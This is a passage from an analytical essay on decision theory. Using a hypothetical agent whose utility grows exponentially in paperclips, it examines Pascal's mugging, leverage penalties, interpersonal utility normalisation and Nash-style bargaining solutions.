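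If the agent's utility is e^(n/2) − 1 instead, each term in the sum for the mean of e^(n/2) is about 18% smaller than the last, and the mean utility is about 3.7. The variance is still infinite, because squaring e^(n/2) brings back the divergent sum. The chance of more than ten paperclips is less than one in a thousand, but these cases contribute about 14% of the mean of e^(n/2). This agent would turn down three paperclips for certain to take the gamble, which has only a one in eight chance of yielding more than three. As *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* points out, a prior that penalises large utilities can still lead an agent to take some long shots.

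Whether the exponential agent's expected utility is finite therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary number. The sum diverges if each extra paperclip halves the probability, but converges if each one cuts it to a third, because 3 is greater than e. A slightly steeper utility function would make the sum diverge again.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) shows how hard it is to justify a choice between such priors. Its Pascal holds that the probability of a promise of x days of bliss being kept falls roughly in proportion to 1/x, and he gives the mugger a 1/2ˣ chance of making that promise. The offer is then worth a few billionths of a day. The mugger then brings in his more powerful boss and explains that if the promise is x days, she will have 2ˣ muggers all making it. That cancels the factor of 1/2ˣ, so the offer's expected value diverges. Pascal can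 restore convergence by making his probabilities fall like 1/2ˣ instead of 1/x, but he admits that his only reason is to keep his wallet.

An exponential agent is in this position from the start, because its utility function multiplies the gains without the boss. It could adopt a prior that falls by a factor of three with each additional paperclip, but it would need some reason to think the world fits that prior.

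Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that refusing the mugger may bring other, equally extravagant rewards, which cancel the mugger's offer if they are symmetric with it. Similarly, agents that hate paperclips would cancel exponential agents that love them if both groups had equally steep utilities, the same measure and the same power. Such paperclip-haters are certainly possible, but it is hard to see why the two groups should match, and Yudkowsky's warning about tiny imbalances applies here too.

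### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason why the probability should shrink in proportion to the stake. As *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains it, a person who really could decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others would be in an extremely unusual position. The others don't each face a mugger, so the chance of being the one who does is around one in 20 quadrillion, which roughly offsets the number of people at stake.

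Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and gave a looser version in *Pascal's Muggle*. If up to ten people can share responsibility for an event, and up to ten decisions can settle someone's fate, a randomly chosen agent has at most a 100/N chance of being responsible for N people's fates. Multiplying that by N lives gives at most 100, however large N is. The complexity penalty is still necessary, because without it the hypotheses about N lives, N + 1 lives and so on could each contribute about the same amount, and the total would diverge.

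Awkwardly, someone who applies the penalty must go on believing that the mugger can't save a googolplex of people, even if he tears open the sky to prove his powers. Yudkowsky estimated that a century of sensory evidence could favour one hypothesis over another by a factor of at most 10 to the power of 10²⁶, which is negligible next to a googolplex. Anyone who applies the penalty would also have to reject a simple and well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

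Large but ordinary stakes cause much less trouble. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would have us start by putting humanity's chance of being able to do anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions or trillions, but 40 bits of evidence can overcome odds of a trillion to one. Yudkowsky calculated that even the prior chance of being among the humans who decide the future of the reachable universe is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes some 226 bits, and our eyes supply around a million bits per second. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought combining the leverage and complexity penalties was the best candidate available, but he still called the problem wide open.

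The counting argument has a more basic problem when the agent is a paperclip-maximiser. The argument works for people because each of the N people affected could have been the one making the decision, but a paperclip could not have been. An agent told that its choice will settle the fate of N paperclips therefore has no reason to be surprised that it is the one choosing, so nothing makes the claim N times less likely.

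Yudkowsky's account includes a version that might fix this by counting "causal nodes" instead of agents. A causal node is any part of the world that affects or is affected by others, which presumably includes paperclips. A randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others. This limit would protect an agent whose utility is linear in paperclips.

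But the penalty wouldn't protect the exponential agent. With 1,000 paperclips at stake, the penalty is a factor of ten and the utility is about 2 × 10⁴³⁴. The penalty falls like 1/n while the utility rises like eⁿ, so their product keeps growing. The penalty would have to fall like e⁻ⁿ to hold the product steady. No way of counting nodes supports that, because having power over 1,000 paperclips doesn't make an agent one of e¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates for the position. Hanson's reasoning is still the best available argument that agents who stand to gain a great deal are correspondingly rare. It works when gains are proportional to the number of things affected, but the gains of the critic's agent grow exponentially.

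### Unlikely claims and rare agents

So far a small measure has behaved just like a small probability, but gains with a small measure can be certain to occur. The mugger is almost certainly lying, so if you make a habit of paying muggers, you will almost certainly lose your money and save nobody. This is a large part of why paying seems foolish. But suppose a universe contains 10⁴⁰ agents and one in 10³⁰ is exponential. Then there are about ten billion exponential agents, and a policy that favours them will produce their gains. The policy's benefits are certain and go to a small minority, so people who distrust long shots because they nearly always fail can't reject it on that ground.

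We don't know that the universe is that large or that it contains any exponential agents. This uncertainty lowers the expected gain, but not by enough to help. If there is an even chance that no such agents exist, 0.7 more paperclips make up for it.

The complexity penalty also works differently here than in the mugger's case. Suppose we use it to estimate how common various kinds of agent are. An exponential agent might take 20 more bits to specify than a linear one, because its utility function is slightly more complicated. That would make it about a million times rarer, but 14 paperclips would be enough to make up for its rarity. The penalty stays the same however many paperclips are at stake, because the same description of the agent's preferences covers any number of them. The mugger's story, for typical numbers, becomes less probable as the promise grows, because a full description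 of it has to include the size of the promise.

However, such preferences could be simple to describe and still very rare. Complexity priors are a poor guide to what evolution or any other real process tends to produce, and nobody has estimated how often such processes would produce an exponential agent. Even if many such agents existed, few might be able to win anything large.

Their recklessness could make this worse. An exponential agent accepts any fair double-or-nothing bet, so most such agents that can find someone to bet with will soon be ruined. But the survivors gain so much that average utility still rises. After ten fair bets starting from one paperclip, one agent in 1,024 has 1,024 paperclips and the rest have none, yet the average utility is about 10⁴⁴¹. Fair gambling reduces the share of agents that hold R paperclips only in proportion to 1/R, which is far too slow to offset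 the exponential growth of utility with R.

We also can't dismiss these agents simply because their measure is small. Kokotajlo argues that it is hard to reject projects with a small chance of affecting the far future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Similarly, a rule that ignored any group making up less than a millionth of the population would also ignore people with some rare diseases.

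A more serious problem is that measure may not be well defined. A share of all agents makes sense in a finite population, but a comment under *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* points out that an infinite universe might look much the same everywhere, with no point easier to single out than any other. There might then be no natural way to assign finite weights to its parts. Yudkowsky suggested giving each possible universe a weight based on its complexity and dividing that weight among its causal nodes. This keeps the total weight finite, but an agent in a universe of N nodes then has a weight proportional to 1/N, and its utility could still be close to e^N if it turned most of the nodes into paperclips.

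### Finite resources

A real agent can't make unlimited paperclips. Yudkowsky uses a figure of 10⁸⁰ atoms for the reachable universe. A one-gram steel paperclip contains about 10²² atoms, so there can't be more than about 10⁵⁸ paperclips. If an exponential agent were certain of this limit, its utility would have a maximum and all its expected utilities would be finite. De Blanc's theorems would no longer apply, because the agent would be ruling out most of the environments they require it to consider. If it gave even a small probability to much larger universes, its expected utilities could diverge again.

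A limit on resources reduces the weighted gain much less. The highest possible utility is around e to the power of 10⁵⁸, and a complexity penalty could offset it only if the description were more than 10⁵⁸ bits long. *Pascal's Muggle* says that a universe of 10⁸⁰ atoms is too small to cause this sort of problem, which is true for people who value lives linearly. For an exponential agent with a measure of 10⁻³⁰, 70 grams of steel is enough to cause it. The gain in a finite universe is therefore limited, contrary to the first premise, but the argument only requires it to exceed the others' losses after weighting.

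The gains also depend on which paperclips each agent counts. Suppose there are ten regions that can't affect one another, and an exponential agent in each wins enough resources for 100 paperclips. If each agent cares only about its own region, their utilities add up to 10 × (e¹⁰⁰ − 1), or about 2.7 × 10⁴⁴. If each cares about the total across all ten, each has a utility of e¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 2 × 10⁴³⁴.

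With separate exponentials, the average gain per region is the share of regions that have such an agent times (e^R − 1), where R is the number of paperclips one region can supply. Adding more regions of the same kind multiplies everyone's gains and losses by the same factor, so it doesn't change how they compare.

If utility is a single exponential of the total number of paperclips in the universe, a large enough universe can make up for any rarity of exponential agents. Suppose that one region in 10³⁰ has such an agent and that each agent wins one paperclip. A universe of 10³² regions then has 100 paperclips, and each agent's utility is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. If other regions already contain 1,000 paperclips, every local gain in utility is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, although the agent makes the same choices between local gambles. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many paperclips whatever the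 agent does, every policy has the same infinite total, so the agent has no basis for choosing.

The critic's description, "exponential in paperclips", fits either reading. The reading with separate regions is easier to defend because it gives finite answers even when the universe is very large. If each region can supply 100 paperclips and one region in 10³⁰ has an exponential agent that wins all 100, the average gain is still about 2.7 × 10¹³ units per region.

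## What happens when such utilities are added up?

The gain of 2.7 × 10¹³ units is measured on the exponential agent's scale, but the losses it has to outweigh are measured on other agents' scales. The agents' preferences don't determine an exchange rate between these scales, so someone has to choose one.

Suppose an exponential agent and a linear agent have to divide resources worth 100 paperclips. If the exponential agent gets x of them, the linear agent has a utility of 100 − x. Let c be the number of the exponential agent's units that equal one of the linear agent's. The total is then

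(100 − x) + (eˣ − 1)/c.

This curve bends upwards whatever c is, so its highest point is always at one end. The exponential agent gets everything if c is below about 2.7 × 10⁴¹ and nothing if c is above that.

We could try to fix c by finding something that the two agents value equally. If the exponential agent's first paperclip counts as much as one unit of the linear agent's resources, c is 1.7 and the exponential agent takes everything. If its hundredth paperclip counts as much as one unit, all 100 together count for only 1.6 units, and the linear agent takes everything. Both choices look fairly natural, and the agents' preferences are the same in both cases.

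Ethical theories raise the same problem. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that if we treat the two theories as agreeing about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view decides almost every real choice about population, because billions of people exist. If we treat them as agreeing about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view decides almost every choice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds an "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Someone who gives this theory even a tiny credence and adds up the raw numbers will end up following it.

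### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member likes one gamble at least as much as another, so does the group. Then the group's utility function is equivalent to a weighted sum,

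u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

for some weights that are zero or greater.

The proof goes roughly as follows. If each member's expected utility is the same under two gambles, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to decide between two gambles averages each member's expected utility, and it must also average the group's. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, perhaps with a constant added.

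The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, notes that it is even consistent with an agent putting all the weight on its own utility function. Harsanyi proposed equal weights, but these don't determine how much each agent counts until the utilities are on a common scale, since multiplying an agent's utilities by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 1,000.

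McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, therefore separate two results that often share a name. Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem gives a weighted sum and doesn't explicitly require comparisons between people. His utilitarian theorem gives an unweighted sum, but only once someone has scaled the utilities to reflect such comparisons. The argument about the exponential agent needs the second result, and the first can't supply the missing scale. (Whether the sum would then measure anyone's welfare is a further question. As Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, explains, Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that numbers representing attitudes to risk need not do so.)

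The agents can't avoid the problem by each choosing their own weights. Suppose two agents each count their own utility double, and each can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 1.5. Both refuse, although each would be better off by 0.5 if both accepted. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a general version of this for agents in separate universes whose contributions to each other's utility add up. If their options vary smoothly and they maximise different weighted sums, some other combination of actions would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. They need a single set of weights, so they have to settle how much the exponential agent counts.

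### Utility monsters

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If we ought to maximise total utility, it seems we ought to sacrifice everything to them. The exponential agent looks like a utility monster, but whether it is one depends on the scale and on the rule for combining utilities.

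Suppose Cookie Monster from *Sesame Street* gets a bazillion units of utility from each cookie. Anyone who maximises the sum of utilities will spend almost everything on cookies for him. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, so his utility ranges only from zero to a bazillionth of a unit. He barely affects the sum, but a rule that maximises the utility of whoever is worst off will keep giving him more, because he stays worst off whatever he gets. Rescaling an agent's utilities can put it in either position without changing any of its preferences.

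The exponential agent can receive most of the paperclips or very few, depending on how utilities are scaled and combined. With the unscaled utilities eˣ − 1 and 100 − x, maximising the sum gives it all 100 paperclips. Helping whoever is worse off gives it only 4.6, which is enough to bring it level with the linear agent. If both utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, helping the worse off gives the exponential agent 96.6 paperclips, because its utility stays close to zero until it has nearly all of them. Each agent then has about 3.4% of its maximum utility. A coin toss for all 100 paperclips would give each an expected 50%, so a rule that uses expected utilities and allows lotteries would select the coin toss.

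### Putting the agents on one scale

A normalisation rule chooses the scales by a formula, so that nobody has to judge how strongly each agent feels. The simplest rule gives every agent the same range, with its worst option at 0 and its best at 1. In the division of 100 paperclips, the sum becomes

(100 − x)/100 + (eˣ − 1)/(e¹⁰⁰ − 1).

The total is exactly 1 if either agent gets everything, and any lottery between those two outcomes has an expected total of 1. An even split has a total of about 0.5, because the exponential agent gets almost no utility from 50 paperclips. The total is lowest, at about 0.06, when the exponential agent gets 95.4 paperclips. Every guaranteed split between the agents is worse than giving everything to either one.

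Another rule rescales utilities so that every agent has the same variance, which is the average squared distance of an agent's utilities from their mean. Variance depends on how likely each option is, so suppose that every split is equally likely. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then 100/√12, or about 28.9, for the linear agent and about 0.07 × e¹⁰⁰ for the exponential agent. After each agent's utilities are divided by its standard deviation, they span a range of about 3.5 for the linear agent and about 14.3 for the exponential agent. The exponential agent's range is 4.1 times as large, so it gets everything.

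MacAskill and colleagues discuss six rules of this type, including these two. If all splits are equally likely, the rules give the following results.

| What the rule makes equal | Exponential agent's full range, as a multiple of the linear agent's | Who gets the 100 paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Best option minus the average | 0.5 | Linear agent |
| Best option minus the worst | 1 | Tie |
| Variance | 4.1 | Exponential agent |
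| Average difference between two options | 17 | Exponential agent |
| Average distance from the median | 25 | Exponential agent |
| Average minus the worst option | 50 | Exponential agent |

These multiples are all far smaller than the astronomical numbers that come from adding raw utilities, which matters a lot if exponential agents are rare. Under equal ranges, the multiple stays at 1 however much is at stake, so exponential agents lose whenever they have less than half the total measure. Under equal variances, it grows roughly as √(R/6), where R is the number of paperclips at stake. An agent with a measure of one in a million then needs about six trillion paperclips to make up for its rarity. With a measure of 10⁻³⁰, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰, more than all the atoms in the reachable universe could supply. So the second premise can fail under these two rules, even though it looked strong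 when the exponential agent's gains were measured in its own units. Under the rule based on the median, the multiple grows as R/4, so 4 × 10³⁰ paperclips would be enough for an agent with a measure of 10⁻³⁰.

### Which options count

The results also depend on treating all splits as equally likely. If there are only two possible splits, each giving everything to one agent, and they are equally likely, all six rules give a tie. Suppose instead that we expect only splits that give the exponential agent between 40 and 60 paperclips, and we set the scales using those. If someone then offers one of the agents all 100, equalizing the variances makes the exponential agent's full range count about 9 × 10¹⁶ times as much as the linear agent's.

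Even the way we describe the options can change the winner. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objects that the variance rule gives a different answer if the list includes several copies of the same option. The same plan written in blue ink and in black ink might count as two options, although no agent cares about the ink. Suppose trivially different ways to give the exponential agent everything make up half the probability, and the rest is spread evenly over the splits. The exponential agent's standard deviation rises to about half its full range. Its full range then counts only about 0.65 times as much as the linear agent's, so the linear agent gets everything. Giving the agents' utilities equal ranges avoids this problem, because copying an option doesn't change the best or the worst.

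MacAskill and colleagues would take the probabilities from the decision-maker's prior, so that the scales don't shift as the decision-maker learns more. But two people with different priors could disagree about which agent should get the paperclips, even if they agreed on the rule and on both agents' preferences.

The scales can also be set separately for each decision or once for all of them. Setting them separately can lead to cycles. Suppose three agents have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first prefers C to B to A, the second prefers A to C to B, and the third prefers B to A to C. When only two options are available, the group chooses the one with more total weight behind it under any of these rules. It therefore chooses B over A and C over B, each with a weight of 0.7, and A over C with a weight of 0.6. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to set the scales once, using the average variance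 over all the decisions that might come up.

As a result, whether the exponential agent wins a dispute depends on which other disputes could have arisen. Suppose a dispute over 10 paperclips and one over 100 are equally likely. Nearly all the variance in the agent's utility comes from the larger dispute, which it wins. In the smaller dispute, its stake is less than 10⁻³⁷ of a unit, compared with about half a unit for the linear agent, so it gets nothing. If we add an equally likely dispute over 1,000 paperclips, the exponential agent wins that one and loses the other two.

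If there is no largest dispute, the exponential agent may lose them all. Its variance is infinite unless each extra paperclip makes a dispute roughly e², or 7.4, times less likely. Dividing by an infinite number doesn't set a scale, and Oesterheld says that equalising ranges is impossible when utilities have no upper limit. But we can impose a limit and then raise it. As we do, the weight of any fixed gain to the exponential agent shrinks towards zero. Under equal ranges, the linear agent's weight shrinks too, but far more slowly.

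In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) list the ability to handle many unbounded theories as an advantage of the equal variances rule. The rule can handle a linear agent if the probability halves with each extra paperclip, but under the same probabilities it gives the exponential agent zero weight. It also gives zero weight to the milder agent with utility e^(n/2) − 1, even though that agent's expected utility is finite. An agent can therefore have well-defined preferences over the available gambles and still get no weight.

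### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the best way to give each party an equal say is to scale the parties' utilities to have equal variance. They write mainly about people who are unsure which ethical theory is true, but they think the arguments also apply to comparisons between people.

They reject equal ranges because of cases like Sophie's. Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. With equal ranges, the first theory's objection to one lie counts as much as utilitarianism's objection to forcing ten billion people into lives of agony. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, even if her credence in the first theory is only 0.000001%.

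Oesterheld makes a similar complaint about compromises between agents. Suppose one agent cares overwhelmingly about a state of the world that it can rarely bring about, and another divides states into good and bad. If their utilities are scaled to the same range, ordinary decisions almost always favour the second agent, so the first has little reason to join. An exponential agent is much like the first, because its utility depends almost entirely on the last few paperclips.

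One of the two positive arguments for equal variances is geometric. We can treat an agent's utilities for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. An agent that is indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, and it has no influence on what the group chooses. Distance from that line is a natural measure of influence, and in ordinary geometry it is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's utilities. Other ways of measuring distance lead to equal ranges or to the rule based on the median. MacAskill and colleagues prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this alone isn't decisive.

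The other part uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we give one agent slightly more weight while knowing almost nothing about what the others want. The chance that this changes the group's choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the agent's utilities for them, and if the choice changes, the agent gains that difference. The agent's expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and averaging these squares over pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Equalising variances thus gives every agent the same expected benefit from a little more weight. If we count only the chance of changing the choice, we get the rule based on the average difference between two options.

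This is a reasonable way to design a voting system for parties who know nothing about each other. It is less convincing when an exponential agent and a linear agent are competing for the same paperclips, since each knows that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Gustafsson also argues, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that when someone is unsure between ethical theories, equalizing the theories' variances can lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every one of those theories, than the opposite choices.

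We also can't be sure that giving agents an equal say measures how much each gains or loses. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a rule like theirs. It might describe how strong different preferences really are, limit the influence of a utility monster whose preferences really are stronger, or help parties reach agreement when there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. They disagree among themselves about whether an equal say is relevant to the first purpose. If it serves only the other two, the exponential agent's 4.1-to-1 advantage comes from a procedure for sharing influence, and we can't conclude that this agent gains more than the linear agent loses.

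### Worse than no deal

Oesterheld calls equalizing variances a promising line of research but doesn't adopt the rule. He wants a compromise to give everyone the same expected gains, and equalizing ranges clearly doesn't do that. If a millionaire and a beggar with different goals give those goals equal weight, half of the millionaire's fortune is spent on the beggar's goals, and the millionaire gets very little back.

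Treutlein argues that equal variances can fail in the same way. Two players each choose between actions a and b. If player 1 switches from a to b, it loses 1 and player 2 gains 3. If player 2 switches from a to b, it loses 1 and player 1 loses 3. The four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
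| a, b | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| b, a | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| b, b | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Without a deal, both players choose a and get 0. If the four outcomes are equally likely, player 1's mean is −2 and player 2's is 1. The squared distances from the mean add up to 10 for each player, so their variances are already equal and the rule doesn't rescale their utilities. The sum is highest when player 1 chooses b and player 2 chooses a. Player 1 then gets −1, so it would have been better off refusing the compromise. Treutlein adds that being updateless wouldn't change this, because even an updateless player has some prior beliefs and will join only if the deal looks worthwhile by them.

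The example is a slightly unfair test of the rule, because player 2 has nothing to offer. No outcome gives player 1 more than 0, and every departure from the status quo leaves player 1 worse off. Someone who only wants to maximise the total might still think player 1 ought to accept a loss.

The objection is stronger in the fight over 100 paperclips, because there both sides could gain from a deal. As in the $100 dispute, both would rather toss a coin for everything than fight a destructive war at even odds. But if their utilities are scaled to have equal variance, with all splits treated as equally likely, maximizing the sum gives the exponential agent everything. The linear agent gets nothing, so it would rather fight.

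Treutlein suspects that any method that starts by normalising utilities can have this problem. He would instead choose the outcome directly, using a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from what each party gets without a deal. He would then work out which weights that outcome implies.

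## Do bargaining solutions remove the problem?

The Nash bargaining solution makes a common scale unnecessary, because it multiplies the parties' gains instead of adding them. Suppose two parties would have utilities of d₁ and d₂ if they failed to agree. This pair of numbers is the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that leave neither party below it, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product

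(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Multiplying the exponential agent's utilities by a billionth makes this product a billion times smaller for every outcome, so the same outcome still comes first. Adding a constant also changes nothing, because it raises u and d equally. The exchange rate c, which settled the dispute when we added the utilities, no longer matters.

John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, set out:

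1. No other available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
3. If the parties lose some options that they weren't going to choose, the outcome stays the same.
4. The outcome depends on the parties' preferences, whichever numbers represent them.

Haggling can also lead to the Nash solution. Treutlein describes a standard model in which the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal brings a small risk that the talks break down for good. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the agreement approaches this solution.

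### Dividing 100 paperclips

Suppose the exponential agent and the linear agent have resources for 100 paperclips to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If they can only agree on a guaranteed split, they maximise

(100 − x)(eˣ − 1).

The maximum occurs where a small fraction of a paperclip would change both agents' gains by the same proportion. For the exponential agent, that proportion is about the same however many paperclips it has, while for the linear agent it is large only when the agent has very little left. The proportions are equal when the linear agent has one paperclip, so the exponential agent gets the other 99. With a million paperclips at stake, it would get 999,999.

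This looks like the hawkish outcome again, but Nash's proof assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries. Suppose the exponential agent gets everything with probability q and the linear agent gets everything otherwise. The product is then

q(e¹⁰⁰ − 1) × 100(1 − q),

which is largest when q is one half. The enormous number is now only a constant factor, so it has no effect on the answer. Both agents also prefer the coin toss to the 99–1 split. The linear agent expects 50 units instead of 1, and the exponential agent expects 50% of its maximum utility instead of 37%.

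A more cautious neighbour would get the same coin toss but value it less. With 1,000 paperclips at stake, the bounded agent from the rebellion example would be as happy with 69.3 paperclips for certain as with an even chance of getting all 1,000. But giving it 69.3 paperclips would divide the exponential agent's utility by about 10³⁰, so the Nash solution is still a coin toss for all 1,000.

### Does a taste for risk help?

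Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that an agent does worse in Nash bargaining if it becomes more risk-averse. The theorem covers disputes between risk-averse parties over guaranteed outcomes. The exponential agent isn't risk-averse, but if we apply Nash's formula to guaranteed splits anyway, it still does better than a more risk-averse agent would. The following table shows how various agents do against a linear opponent.

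| Agent's utility from x paperclips | Guaranteed splits only | Lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| x | 50 | 50 on average |
| x² | 66.7 | 50% chance of all 100 |
| eˣ − 1 | 99 | 50% chance of all 100 |

If agents can agree to lotteries, an agent gains from being less risk-averse only until it becomes risk-neutral. Volij and Winter point out that two risk-seeking agents each get a 50% chance of getting everything, however strong their taste for risk. They find this odd, because one would expect attitudes to gambling to affect an outcome that is itself a gamble. They try an alternative to expected utility theory, in which agents value money linearly but distort probabilities. In that theory, an agent that becomes more risk-seeking does worse and its opponent does better.

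Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the 1981 theorem is fragile even in the setting it was proved for. A bargainer is tougher when a slightly larger share would raise its gain by a greater proportion at the point of settlement. That proportion depends on the bargainer's attitude to gambles that could end in breakdown or something nearly as bad. They show that an agent can be more risk-averse than another about every other gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against all opponents.

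Risk aversion can even be an advantage. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A risk-averse player needs better terms before it will accept one. Suppose each agent already owns 50 of the 100 paperclips and keeps them if the talks fail. The exponential agent wants to gamble for all 100, but the linear agent could now lose its 50. The Nash solution gives the linear agent a 75% chance of winning. If that agent is instead risk-averse, with utility √x, its chance rises to about 85%.

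Osborne reaches a similar result in a model where the players choose their moves strategically. One player's greater risk aversion can leave the opponent worse off, and a player may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. These results don't suggest that an exponential agent gains an advantage over its neighbours just by having a steep utility curve, provided the agents can draw lots and rely on the result.

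### Counting heads

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a solution in which each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. The main change is to drop Nash's condition that removing unchosen options shouldn't affect the outcome. The solution instead requires, roughly, that a party shouldn't do worse because its best possible outcome has improved.

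For two agents dividing 100 paperclips, this is the same as rescaling both utilities to the same range and then helping whoever is worse off. The result is therefore the same as before. The exponential agent gets 96.6 paperclips if the split must be guaranteed, and the agents toss a fair coin for all 100 if lotteries are allowed.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give different results when several agents share a goal. Treutlein imagines three players dividing a surplus of one unit, where two of them have the same goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared goal and half to the third player's goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, the same total the two players would get if their goals were separate. Treutlein prefers the Nash result. He also thinks agents who can't communicate are more likely to converge on the Nash solution, because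 it is simpler and more arguments support it.

The difference matters a great deal for rare agents. If one exponential agent faces 999,999 linear agents with a common goal, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule still gives the exponential agent a 50% chance q of getting everything. Under Nash's rule, q is only one in a million, because that value maximizes the Nash product q(1 − q)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹.

We can write this without counting individual agents. Let the exponential agents have measure m and everyone else have measure 1 − m. Raising each side's gain to the power of its measure, and taking the logarithm, gives

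m·log(q) + (1 − m)·log(1 − q),

once we leave out constants. The slope of this expression is m/q − (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = m. An exponential agent with a measure of 10⁻³⁰ therefore gets a 10⁻³⁰ chance of everything. With 100 paperclips at stake, it values that chance as highly as about 31 paperclips for certain. The others lose almost nothing.

Anbarci and Sun credit the weighted Nash solution to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. Treutlein notes that dropping Nash's symmetry axiom allows any set of positive weights. So the remaining axioms permit using measure as the weight, but they don't require it.

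Scott Garrabrant has proposed a similar rule, called "geometric rationality", for choosing behind a veil of ignorance. The chooser maximises the expected logarithm of expected utility. The inner expectation covers what might happen to each agent, and the outer one covers which agent the chooser might be. The rule is appealing partly because it reconciles the two rules that Cookie Monster and Oscar the Grouch could exploit. If we scale each agent's utilities so that its expected utility at the solution is 1, the solution has the highest possible weighted sum of expected utilities, and no other option gives the worst-off agent more.

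In the paperclip case, giving both agents' utilities equal ranges makes every lottery's sum the same, so all the lotteries tie. Taking logarithms breaks the tie and gives each side a chance equal to its measure.

This result depends heavily on the lotteries. With guaranteed splits, the logarithm of an exponential agent's utility grows in proportion to its paperclips, while the logarithm of everyone else's utility grows much more slowly. If the exponential agents have measure m and more than 1/m paperclips are at stake, the rule leaves about 1/m paperclips for everyone else and gives the exponential agents the rest. For example, if their measure is one in a million and a billion paperclips are at stake, the rest of the population shares about a million. The logarithm therefore protects a population much less if it can't enforce the result of a lottery.

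### What the logarithm costs

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. A group that maximises the Nash product violates this axiom.

Suppose an exponential agent and a linear agent have equal weights, and an accident outside their control has a 50% chance of giving the linear agent all 100 paperclips. If no accident were possible, they would toss a coin for the paperclips. Because one is possible, the best plan is to give everything to the exponential agent if the accident doesn't happen, so that each agent has a 50% chance overall. Tossing a coin at that stage would leave the exponential agent with only a 25% chance.

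If the accident doesn't happen, the linear agent will want to renegotiate and toss the coin after all. A group that always gave in could lose money, because it would pay beforehand to replace the coin toss with the better plan, then pay again afterwards to switch back. An updateless group avoids this by keeping to the better plan. The linear agent had its chance to win and lost, so it has no complaint about the arrangement.

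Harsanyi's theorem raises a more basic objection, since it leads to a weighted sum rather than a product. Defenders of the product can reply that maximizing it is a procedure for settling disputes, and that a fair procedure for several agents needn't resemble one agent's preferences.

*Geometric UDT* takes a middle course, using the Nash product to choose a policy that an updateless agent then follows. In its main example, an agent thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what matters, and will soon find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. On either hypothesis, what happens in the other possible world counts as much as what happens in the actual one. Making only rainbows has an expected value of 100, while making whichever turns out to matter has an expected value of 95. So an updateless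 agent that maximizes expected value makes rainbows even after it learns that only puppies matter.

The proposal treats the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the agent defaults to making whatever it learns is valuable. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the agent keeps to that default. It would do the same if rainbows were worth e¹⁰⁰ instead of 100.

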